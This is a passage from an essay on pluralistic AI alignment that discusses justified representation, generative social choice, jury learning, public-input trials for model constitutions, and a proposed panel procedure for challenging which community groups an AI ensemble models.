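Voting theory offers another way to avoid listing the groups: guarantee something to every group that could exist. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) considers elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates and a fixed number of candidates win. It proposes that if a group of at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, where n is the number of voters and k the number of places, at least one member of the group must approve one of the winners. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) gives the n/k threshold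 explicitly in its formal definition.

Suppose 100 residents of Ruth's city vote on statements about the main street, and the city will publish five. Sixty residents approve the same five statements in favour of closing the street. Twenty approve only a statement asking the city to keep the bus stop and add benches, and 20 approve only a statement asking it to keep the cars. If the city publishes the five most popular statements, all five will be the ones the 60 approve. Justified representation rules this out. With five places, it requires that in any fifth of the voters who all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the list. The city must therefore publish both the bus stop statement and the cars statement.

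Nobody has to define either group beforehand. The rule applies to any 20 people, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people from 100. Ruth and 19 strangers get the same protection as the members of an organised lobby. Aziz and colleagues prove that a list satisfying the rule exists whatever the votes.

The protection is weak, though. A group of 20 needs only one satisfied member to meet the requirement, and a group of 19 has no protection even if its members agree completely. Whoever sets the number of places also sets how many voters must share a view for it to be protected. With five places, the threshold is 20% of voters, and protecting a view held by 1% would take 100 places.

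### Statements that nobody had written yet

In these elections, voters choose from a fixed list of candidates. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to write new statements, so that the guarantee covers every statement someone could have made. It also replaces approval with ratings and matches each participant to one statement on the list, with equal numbers (up to rounding) matched to each. Its condition, balanced justified representation, fails if some group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement "excellent", say, while each of them rates their assigned statement lower.

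The balancing matters if the list is supposed to show how common each view is. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up, describes a list that gives a statement and its opposite equal space although one has far more supporters. Such a list can satisfy an unbalanced version of the rule and still be highly misleading.

For 100 people and five places, the process works as follows:

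1. Ask the language model for the statement that would get the best possible rating from its 20th keenest supporter.
2. Add the statement to the list.
3. Predict every remaining person's rating of it, and set aside the 20 who like it most.
4. Repeat with the people who are left until the list has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that this process always satisfies their condition if the model's statements and predictions are perfect. In their tests, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

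GPT-4o was poor at working out which 20 people could agree. Fish and colleagues therefore had it rate every participant on 50 features taken from the participants' own answers, and used a clustering algorithm to find people with similar ratings. Although the theory needs no groups, the software infers clusters, as Polis does. The clusters have a smaller role than in Polis because they are used only to suggest statements. The software then compares the statements by their predicted ratings from all the remaining participants, and discards the clusters without describing them to anyone.

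In August 2024, researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one said it did less than "well".

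Asking GPT-4o for five statements, with everyone's answers in the prompt, did nearly as well, with 78 and three. The difference of six people in 100 could easily be chance. The better evidence for the process comes from looking for groups whose members would all have been better served by one of the other method's statements. The largest such group had five members for the process's list and nine for GPT-4o's, and a group of twenty would have broken the rule. But these checks used only the ten statements from the two methods, so they can't rule out a better statement that neither produced.

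### Choosing the jury in the open

Another approach is to let a system's users decide whose views count, and to require them to do so openly. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues did this for detecting toxic comments. Their dataset had 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Raters disagreed with one another about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic.

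They trained a model to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. Whoever deploys the system fills 12 jury seats by describing the jurors, for instance as six conservatives and six liberals, or by naming individuals. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It also shows each juror's predicted vote, how often a different draw would have changed the outcome, and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

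This method uses groups only to fill seats. The model predicts each individual's ratings, and the results suggest this is worth doing. A standard classifier was off by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 4. A version given only people's groups, such as their gender, race and politics, was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also learned about each person, was off by 0.61. Group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

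Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for an imaginary platform, and Gordon and colleagues could analyse 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. However, moderators could choose only from the traits that the dataset's makers recorded, so they might not be able to ask for jurors who use wheelchairs or live in the countryside.

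Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the idea to a language model's answers. She gives each juror a personal reward function, built as a mixture of a few shared ones, so adding a juror takes only a few comparisons. The jurors rank several candidate answers and vote. She tested the voting on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, drawing jurors at random but in equal numbers from each period, so the periods still served as groups. She leaves the question of what makes a jury representative to future work.

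Users could also describe themselves without a label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller et al., 2026) presents a method that uses anonymous feedback to learn the main ways people's preferences differ, then adapts to a new user by asking a few questions. The paper tests the method on control tasks, in which a program learns to operate a body, and not on language models.

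### Someone still picks the people and the answers

A builder who doesn't name groups still has to decide which people to include. The ensembles of reward functions reproduce the opinions of whoever judged the data, and in PersonalLLM the judges were other reward models. A jury with the same makeup as the toxicity dataset's annotators would be 74% White. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim to be pluralistic can't be tested until someone states whose preferences define success, and this applies equally to a system without groups.

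Someone or something also has to supply the answers. Halpern and colleagues measure calibration on pairs of answers written by a base model. If that model never writes an answer about bus stops and benches, an ensemble can be perfectly calibrated even though no one has asked Ruth about the thing she cares about. The five careful answers about the Bible probably arose this way, since the reward models could only choose from what the base model had written.

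The best defense of sampling people at random is that it requires fewer judgments than listing groups. The builder doesn't have to decide in advance whether religion matters more than region, but does have to decide where the population ends. That can be contentious, since motorists from the suburbs may want a say about the main street.

A weakness of this reply is that a random sample can miss small groups entirely. The usual remedy is to set quotas, which requires naming groups. Fish and colleagues matched their samples to US residents by gender and 2020 vote, so they named some groups when recruiting, although the process that followed named none.

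For choosing answers, they propose "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and the organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a group that the list failed to represent. Ruth could then write the statement that the model missed. Nothing comparable exists yet for reward functions.

### Nobody to object on the group's behalf

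If a model is labelled as representing motorists, motorists can check whether it does. A reward function labelled only "number three" gives no group anything to check, and there may be no fact about whom it represents. In the earlier example, 70% of a country wants a higher minimum wage and 70% wants fewer asylum seekers. A calibrated ensemble can match both figures, unlike the left-centre-right pool, but anywhere from 40% to 70% of the people could hold both views. The figures can be matched exactly by an ensemble with one function for people who want both policies and another for people who want neither, or by one that also has functions for people who want only one.

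Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that, without knowing who gave which judgment, infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same shares of judgments, so they aim for any ensemble that fits. They also acknowledge that comparing answers two at a time doesn't reveal how many people like each one best. If half of a city ranks three plans A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly when people's rankings are completely random, but then B is the favourite of a third of them.

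*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that finding the single policy with the highest average reward across different types of people may require knowing each annotator's identity or type, information that datasets often lack.

Defenders of these methods can fairly say that an individual function can't misrepresent motorists if it doesn't claim to speak for them, but this doesn't excuse the ensemble's results. An ensemble could match the overall figures and still give motorists and cyclists the answers that suit the other group, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups with reversed opinions. Without labels, nobody could show that this had happened. Builders could detect it by collecting group labels for testing, but not for training, and measuring how well the system serves each group.

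Generative social choice offers a stronger answer. Each participant can read the statement the process matched to them and say whether it fits. If any 20 people find a statement they would all rate above a certain level, and none of them rates their matched statement above that level, they have proved that the list breaks the rule. They don't have to convince anyone that they are a community, so groups no builder would have thought of can object. But they have to find one another first, which is easier for a group that is already named and organized.

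### Claims that don't depend on numbers

Some groups have a claim to be heard because of their history. The Sámi, an Indigenous people, make up roughly 1% of Norway's population. In 2021, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the right of Sámi reindeer herders to practise their culture. That right didn't depend on how many Norwegians shared the herders' opinion. A random sample of 100 Norwegians would probably include one Sámi person or none, so with five places to fill, justified representation would not guarantee the herders one.

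The point applies to every method that counts people equally and looks only at their preferences. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind so far with provable guarantees of representation, but adds that every explicit way of combining opinions enforces a particular account of representation. Proportionality is one such account, and it doesn't consider treaties or histories of dispossession.

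One reply is that rights should limit what a government may do with the results, but needn't affect how a system summarises opinion. A list of statements that accurately reflects Norwegian opinion on wind power doesn't take away anyone's pasture. This reply is persuasive for an opinion survey, but less so for an assistant that answers questions about wind farms, because its users may never hear the herders' argument and may include the officials who issue the licences.

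Jury learning can give a group more say on subjects that concern it. Gordon and colleagues describe juries whose makeup changes with the subject, such as one that reserves seats for women when a comment concerns women's rights. An operator could reserve seats for Sámi herders in the same way if the data included enough of them, but would have to name the group to do it.

### When a name is still needed

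For some purposes, a builder doesn't need to list the groups in advance. A city summarising what participants in a consultation think should let the groups emerge from their judgments, because the participants are the population and can check the result. The same goes for estimating how a country divides on a question, if the sample is good. A list chosen in advance would add the builder's assumptions about which differences matter.

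The builder needs named groups to test whether the system serves some groups worse than others. The builder also needs them if a group has a right to be consulted, or if the system judges speech about a particular group, whose members may recognise an insult that others miss.

The need to name groups is clearest when a user asks to hear from a particular tradition. For example, someone with a dying parent might ask how Catholic moral theology regards assisted dying. An ensemble learned from anonymous judgments might contain a function that opposes assisted dying, with a weight of 0.3. That function would combine the judgments of Catholics, doctors who worry about pressure on patients, and disability campaigners, without separating their reasons. Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing the model whose persona or description best matches what the user wants, but someone would have to write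 the description, which would mean naming the view.

Better data on Catholics' preferences wouldn't solve this either. Many Catholics support assisted dying although their church opposes it, so a model that accurately predicted their votes would give the user the wrong answer. The user is asking about a body of teaching, with texts and arguments that have developed over centuries. The builder therefore has to name the tradition, choose sources and find people who know it well enough to judge whether the model's answer is faithful to it.

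## What would make the choice of groups legitimate and open to challenge?

A user who asks how Catholic moral theology regards assisted dying has already chosen the group. In most other cases the builder chooses the groups, on behalf of people who never asked for a list. That choice would be easier to accept if it were legitimate and contestable. A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept its authority, even when they would have decided differently. It is contestable if the people it affects can, in practice, challenge it and get it changed. A list could be legitimate but not contestable if an elected parliament fixed it for fifty years, or contestable but not legitimate if a company with no standing to draw it up corrected every error people pointed out.

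### A vote cannot settle who votes

Even if people vote on which groups to include, someone first has to decide who may vote, and putting that question to a vote requires another electorate. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. The United Kingdom's 1918 general election illustrates it. Sinn Féin, which wanted an independent republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Unionists won most of the seats in the six counties that later became Northern Ireland, and parties opposed to a republic won across the United Kingdom as a whole. Each count produced a majority, but counting could not show which territory was the right one to count.

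If the builder of an ensemble asks people to vote on whether the Sámi should have a model, the result may depend on whether the voters are the Sámi, all Norwegians or everyone who uses the system. The philosopher Iason Gabriel concludes more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that formal methods of combining preferences seem unable to settle questions about standing, meaning whose preferences count.

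Theorists have two main answers to who should get a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes only those who have to live under its authority, as citizens live under a law.

Conitzer and colleagues start from the all-affected principle to define whose feedback should ideally shape an AI system. For an ensemble used worldwide, that includes the users, the members of every group in the pool, and many people who never use it. Ziems and colleagues note that a model that helps doctors write clinical notes also affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. They concede that listing everyone affected can seem intractable, and suggest starting with people who have no part in design decisions and people the system is most likely to harm.

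A random sample of everyone affected would miss small groups. A panel of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population would almost certainly have no Sámi member, although the Sámi have more at stake than anyone else in whether a Sámi model exists. The principle therefore works better for deciding who may object than for deciding who may vote.

The all-subjected principle has the opposite fault, because it would give almost nobody a claim against a voluntary product. No one has to obey a chatbot, and a user who dislikes its list of groups can close it. This changes when an institution relies on the system. If an immigration officer consults an ensemble about conditions in an applicant's country, the applicant is subject to a decision that the ensemble helped to shape.

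Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that preventing illegitimate coercion is a more promising reason for involving the public than preventing illegitimate authority. But the coercion argument succeeds only if alignment can coerce users, that coercion would be illegitimate, and a democratic process would cure it while a process run by experts would not. They also recommend safeguards against AI monopolies. These safeguards would matter here because a user with several systems to choose from can leave one whose list of communities is bad.

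An electorate therefore makes sense for some ensembles. A national agency, for example, can consult the country's residents and the foreigners whose cases it decides. But a consumer product used in a hundred countries has no natural electorate, so its builder has to earn legitimacy in other ways, mainly by giving reasons for its choice of groups and a hearing to people who lose out.

### Five choices behind the word "pluralistic"

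Suppose the builder settles on a population and asks it for its views. Most of the decisions that shape the ensemble would still be the builder's. A framework called COMAL, set out in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, separates five of them, and Mushkani traces the same five to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Here is how they apply to the default pool of Modular Pluralism:

- **Criteria:** what the system counts as a value. The pool has no stated definition, and its models learn whatever their texts contain.
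- **Origin:** whose values they are. They belong to the writers at American news outlets and the people who post on Reddit.
- **Measurement:** how the builder gets at them. The models learn to predict the next word of a text.
- **Aggregation:** how the system combines them. The base model writes a summary, or the system averages with equal weights.
- **Legitimacy:** why these people were entitled to make the other four choices, and by what process. Feng and colleagues published no argument on this point.

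If each of the first four choices had only five defensible options, a builder could make 625 different systems and call every one of them pluralistic. The COMAL paper similarly argues that the space of possibilities is much larger than developers usually recognise, and that projects described as pluralistic or collective can still fall short of democratic legitimacy. Asking a thousand people for their opinions draws the values from more people, but it doesn't give them any authority over the criteria, the measurement, the aggregation or who else the builder asks.

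Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, distinguishes the first-order choice of values from the second-order choice of who may choose them and how. Developers who skip the second-order choice risk "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial diversity hides a system that follows one set of values. In her 2024 talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh reported that projects differ in the options they pick, including which populations they consult, and give little justification for their choices.

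One objection is that somebody also has to choose the process for choosing, and so on without end. Kasirzadeh accepts that no single implementation of pluralism is correct, and argues that insisting on one would contradict pluralism itself. Her framework can therefore expose a builder who gave no reasons, but it can't rank two builders who gave different good ones. She proposes a "value card" that records the choices at both levels. Mushkani cautions that disclosing a decision in such a document doesn't transfer any authority over it.

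These requirements seem far too demanding for a research prototype. Gabriel suggests that legitimacy may not matter for less powerful systems, but that those operating at a national or international scale may need people's active endorsement.

### Four possible authorities

The developer, a representative public panel, the communities themselves or the state could decide which groups are included. Who has that authority may also depend on the context, since *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) interprets Kasirzadeh's question as being about who has the authority to choose in which contexts.

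Developers currently choose the groups, which has some advantages. They know which texts exist, are legally responsible for the product and can correct an error within days. They can also explain their choices in public. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. But the company also decides which criticisms to accept, and developers have an interest in a list of groups that costs little and causes no trouble.

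Hiring ethics experts to draw up the list doesn't remove the difficulty. According to Steingrüber and Baum, experts could justify imposing an answer if they could show that it was correct. But reasonable people disagree about such answers and about whether correct ones exist, so that justification is missing. Democratic procedures are meant to provide a political justification instead, which is that everyone affected had a say.

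A public panel could make the choice of groups legitimate. Conitzer and colleagues describe several ways to form one, such as drawing a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. A panel drawn by lot has no product to sell and can question witnesses.

Supporters also sometimes claim that larger groups make better decisions, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 voters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters are rarely independent, that the theorem could also justify letting a group of experts decide, and that it assumes the question has a correct answer. Some questions about a pool have factual answers, such as whether members recognise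 their model's comments, but whether bus passengers deserve a model probably isn't one of them. The panel's claim to decide that question therefore rests on its fairness.

Communities know their own boundaries better than a panel does. But they can't settle disputes between two organisations that claim to speak for the same people, and leaders may try to stop dissenters from getting their own model. If groups could admit themselves, they would also have a reason to split, since two equally weighted models count for more than one.

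The state has elected officials, courts and the power to enforce a decision, but it may also be what a minority most needs protection from. Turkey, relying on a 1923 treaty, recognises Greeks, Armenians and Jews as minorities, so a pool copied from its list would leave out the Kurds, who make up roughly a fifth of the population. A worldwide system would also have to reconcile the lists of nearly 200 states.

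None of the four should make the whole decision alone. Steingrüber and Baum likewise expect that neither experts nor the public will be enough alone, and describe combinations in which, for example, the public supplies judgments and experts add reasons the public missed. For an ensemble, the developer could draft the list of groups and run the tests, a panel could decide disputed cases, and communities could control whether a model speaks in their name. The state could guarantee that the procedure exists and respects people's rights, without editing the list.

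### What the public decided in the trials

AI companies have already run trials of public input. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write one.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance it by race because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a modified version of Polis, the consultation platform. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything a constitution couldn't implement, which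 left 275 statements. The average participant cast 34 votes, enough to cover about an eighth of them.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the two groups, and kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score kept was 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would score 0.7225 and just miss.

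Multiplying protects a minority, because a statement that either group dislikes scores badly. But it also means that the clustering affects which statements score well. Members of a third cluster would have had the same power to lower a statement's score, and the software determined whether there was one. No participant chose the groups, named them or knew which one they were in while voting.

The public constitution had only about half of its concepts in common with the company's version. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test than one trained on the company's version, and did about as well on mathematics and general knowledge. Its answers were also two to three percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the whole spectrum.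 Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People who help to decide how an AI system behaves may not want it to mirror their views, so a builder can't assume that a public panel would ask for an ensemble.

According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the experiment's publicly chosen principles in its later models. They classify the experiment, and the similar ones they review, as consultation, in which people provide input but have no power over the final system.

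OpenAI's trial went further in changing a live document but gave participants less control over the questions. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, reviewed between five and twenty prompts each. All participants could read English. OpenAI selected the prompts, and participants ranked four answers to each one and explained their ranking.

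A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and models turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI lists legitimacy as a concern because a process with so many automated steps may be hard to interpret.

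The trial looked for preferences that participants shared, which suits a single set of default rules. An ensemble needs preferences that differ between its groups, and OpenAI's follow-up comes closer to providing them. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the same participants had rated or written for each prompt, in a full version and a condensed one with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool.

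One of their prompts asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a request to explain the Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary, and the condensed version contains neither. Participants also couldn't see the criteria that others had written, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. Members of a small group with a distinctive concern therefore couldn't find out that others shared it.

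None of these trials let participants choose the groups. The organisers defined the public, and software produced any groups within it. The trials show that about a thousand people can deal with hard questions about AI behaviour at a modest cost, so having a panel review a list of communities seems feasible, though nobody has published a trial of such a panel.

### Fixed groups and groups that form themselves

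Divided societies faced this problem long before AI. In a 1995 essay, the political scientist Arend Lijphart compared two ways of identifying the groups that share power in such societies. Under predetermination, a constitution names the groups, while under self-determination, neutral rules let people form whatever groups they like.

Cyprus's 1960 constitution is an example of predetermination. It divided citizens into a Greek and a Turkish community and gave them 35 and 15 seats in parliament. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to join one or the other. Proportional elections are an example of self-determination, since anyone can found a party and parties win seats in proportion to their votes. Dutch school funding works similarly. Since 1917 the state has paid for religious schools on the same terms as public ones, and when Muslim and Hindu families arrived decades later, they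 could open schools without anyone having to amend a list of recognized groups.

Lijphart generally preferred self-determination. It spares the state from deciding which groups deserve recognition, doesn't force individuals into a category, and adjusts when the population changes. But predetermination has one advantage, since reserved seats can guarantee a small group more influence than its size would give it.

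Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution shows how a fixed list of groups can exclude people. Part of the 1995 peace agreement, it reserves the three places in the state presidency and all the seats in one chamber of parliament for Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, therefore could not stand for either. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. The court accepted that the arrangement had served to end a brutal war, but found that the country had since made progress and that there were ways to share power without shutting people out completely.

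In *Zornić* (2014), the court ruled in favour of a woman who could not stand for election because she refused to declare any ethnic affiliation and described herself simply as a citizen. Fifteen years after the 2009 ruling, Bosnia still hadn't amended its constitution to comply. Amendments need the approval of a parliament in which the three recognised peoples hold every seat in one chamber.

Leaving a group out of an ensemble does far less harm than leaving it out of a fixed political list like Bosnia's, but builders can still learn from such lists. The reasons for a list can stop applying, as they did in Bosnia, so every list needs a date on which someone has to justify it again. Groups already on the list should not be able to veto new ones. People who decline to join any group also need a way to be heard, and builders can include their answers in the ensemble's surveys without assigning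 them to a community.

Generic rules for admission would make an ensemble more like the Dutch schools than like Cyprus. They wouldn't be enough for a group like the Sámi, whose claim rests on rights rather than numbers. A reserved place is easier to defend for such groups.

### The right not to be modelled

The groups discussed so far have wanted to be included in the ensemble. Some groups want to stay out, and others would accept a model only on their own terms.

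The strongest tradition of thought about this kind of legitimacy is Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern how others collect, own and use data about them. First Nations in Canada have applied a version of it since 1998, called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Unlike ordinary privacy law, which protects individuals, the principle also protects the group.

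Individual consent may not be enough when research concerns a whole group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, gave blood samples to Arizona State University, believing that the research concerned diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, which touched on the tribe's own account of its origins. Such studies concern every member, including those who never gave blood. The university returned the samples in 2010 and paid $700,000.

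A community model involves the same kind of claim about people who wrote none of its training text. Most of the people who did write it haven't agreed to this either. Ziems and colleagues note that developers use many people's online data without their consent or even their awareness. People who post in a forum agree to let others read their posts, but that doesn't mean they agree to have a model represent the forum.

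A community can refuse to take part and still build its own technology. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It released its tools under a licence that keeps control with Māori and has declined to give the data to outside companies.

It is harder to say who can refuse on a group's behalf. The Sámi in Norway elect a parliament and the Havasupai have a tribal council, but conservatives and motorists have no comparable body. A reasonable rule would treat a refusal as binding if it comes from a body the members choose. For other groups, the builder could survey members and respect a clear majority. In either case, individuals could withdraw their own text.

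A group's refusal should stop the ensemble from speaking as the group, but not from describing it. Otherwise the movement against the minority's citizenship could escape scrutiny by opting out, and a church could prevent its dissenters from explaining what they disagree with.

If a group opts out, the base model still contains what it learned about the group from general training. When a user asks for that group's perspective, the system should explain that the community asked not to have a model and refer the user to what the group has published, instead of answering with the model of the most similar group.

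If a group opts out of an ensemble used to estimate public opinion, the builder should report the uncertainty this creates. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the population, and half of everyone else supports a policy. Reporting 50% support would assume that the missing group is evenly split too. The builder should report that support is between 45% and 55%, unless the group accepts an ordinary survey that can narrow the range.

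### A procedure for challenge

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that AI governance often has no mechanism for deciding contested cases. Mushkani's warning signs include having no way to appeal against a category and no event that would trigger a revision.

Linguistics already has a procedure that an ensemble could adapt. The ISO 639-3 standard assigns a three-letter code to each of the world's languages. Anyone can apply to create, split, merge or retire a code. SIL International, which maintains the codes, publishes the applications for comment and decides on them once a year. Linguists have criticised this arrangement partly because SIL is a Christian missionary organisation with its own interest in languages, so an ensemble would need a more independent body to make the decisions.

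The procedure would begin with a published list. For every group it would give the boundary rule, the sources of text and their dates, the weight, the reason for including the group, and the alternatives that the builder rejected. It would also include the list of missing groups described earlier. People could then make five kinds of application:

| Application | Who may apply | Evidence required |
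|---|---|---|
| Add a group | 25 people who would belong to it, or an organisation they belong to | Questions on which the system omits their view |
| Split a group | 25 members | Survey answers showing that the parts differ on several unrelated questions |
| Merge groups | Anyone | Comments that members of the two groups can't tell apart |
| Correct a group | Any member | Comments that most members reject, or text that isn't theirs |
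| Remove a group | Members who refuse a model, or people its comments target | A valid refusal, or harm under the published tests for admission |

Ordinary people have to be able to gather the evidence an application requires. People applying to add a group would only have to show that something is missing, and the builder would then pay for any survey. The 25 signatures are meant to discourage frivolous applications, not to measure a group's importance.

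A panel of seven would decide. Four members would be chosen by lot from a pool of the public, and the other three would be a survey statistician, a lawyer and someone with experience of community organising. None of them could work for the builder or belong to an organisation involved in the case. The builder would fund the panel several years in advance through a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. That board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. The panel's decisions on the list would also be binding, unless the builder published a legal or safety reason for refusing, which the panel could answer in public.

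The builder would have 30 days to respond to an application. A 60-day comment period would follow, after which the panel would have 30 days to decide and the builder would have 60 days to carry out the decision. During that time the system would mark a disputed group's comments as disputed. Every two years the panel would review the whole list, including groups nobody had complained about, and any group whose inclusion the builder could no longer justify would lose its place.

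### Ruth applies

Suppose Ruth's city runs an ensemble with models of motorists, cyclists and shopkeepers. She and 30 people from a seniors' club could use this procedure to apply for a model of bus passengers. They would attach the ensemble's answers to ten questions about closing the main street. Only one answer mentions how far people would have to walk.

The city replies that bus passengers are already in the pool, because many of them are also shopkeepers, cyclists or motorists. During the comment period, the cyclists' association objects that a new model would add another voice against the closure. Some wheelchair users write that they want the street closed, because parked cars block the ramps.

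The panel asks the city to survey 200 residents, 60 of whom find it difficult to walk 300 metres. Among those 60, 58% oppose the closure, compared with 45% of the others. The margin of error on that gap is about 15 points, so it could be due to chance. But 85% of the 60 call a bus stop near the shops essential, compared with 40% of the others, and that gap is much too large to be due to chance.

The panel therefore rejects Ruth's application as written and instead approves a group of residents who find walking difficult, whether or not they take the bus. The group's model must present both positions on the closure, which partly answers the cyclists' objection. The city will use the model only in written summaries, because the survey shows that these residents also belong to the other groups and would count twice in an average. The city pays 40 of these residents, including wheelchair users,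 for interviews to train the model.

Three months later, the city asks the ten questions again, and eight of the answers mention the walking distance. For the other two, the model's response included it, but the base model left it out of the summary. Because changing the list can't fix that, the panel sends the two answers to the team responsible for the base model. Ruth didn't get the group she asked for, but the bus stop is now part of the discussion, and she has a written explanation of why the rest of her request was refused.

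### Cost, capture and unpaid work

Such a procedure costs far more than the models do. A research group couldn't afford it and doesn't need it, since a published list, a contact address and a log of complaints would be enough for a prototype. A company whose system answers millions of people could pay for the panel, and could limit the cost by deciding similar applications together once a year, as SIL does. Surveys in countries where the builder has no staff would be the expensive part, and a builder who can't afford them should probably not claim to represent communities there.

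Capture by activists is a more serious worry. Organised groups will file more and better applications and dominate the comment period. The survey is the main protection because it reaches members who didn't apply, and in Ruth's case its results took precedence over some of the applicants' claims. Publishing who funds each application would also help. Separating a group's weight from its number of models removes much of a group's incentive to split.

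These measures do less for people who are too scattered or busy to apply. A home carer on night shifts may have no group like Ruth's seniors' club. The two-yearly review has to look for such people, for instance by asking a random sample of residents what the system's answers leave out. The panel should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the list is complete.

Under this procedure, communities also do work that benefits the builder. Peter and Devlin cite the term "participation-washing" for projects that look inclusive while using cheap or free labour and giving communities no real influence. Paying participants addresses the complaint about labour and costs relatively little. Anthropic's trial paid its model raters at least $15.50 an hour. At that rate, half an hour from each of Ruth's 200 respondents would cost $1,550. Applicants who gather evidence should also be paid, whether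 or not they win.

Payment can also distort answers, though. Peter and Devlin report that annotators under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants. The payments should therefore come from the panel's trust, not the builder, and survey respondents should not have to guess which result would please the city.
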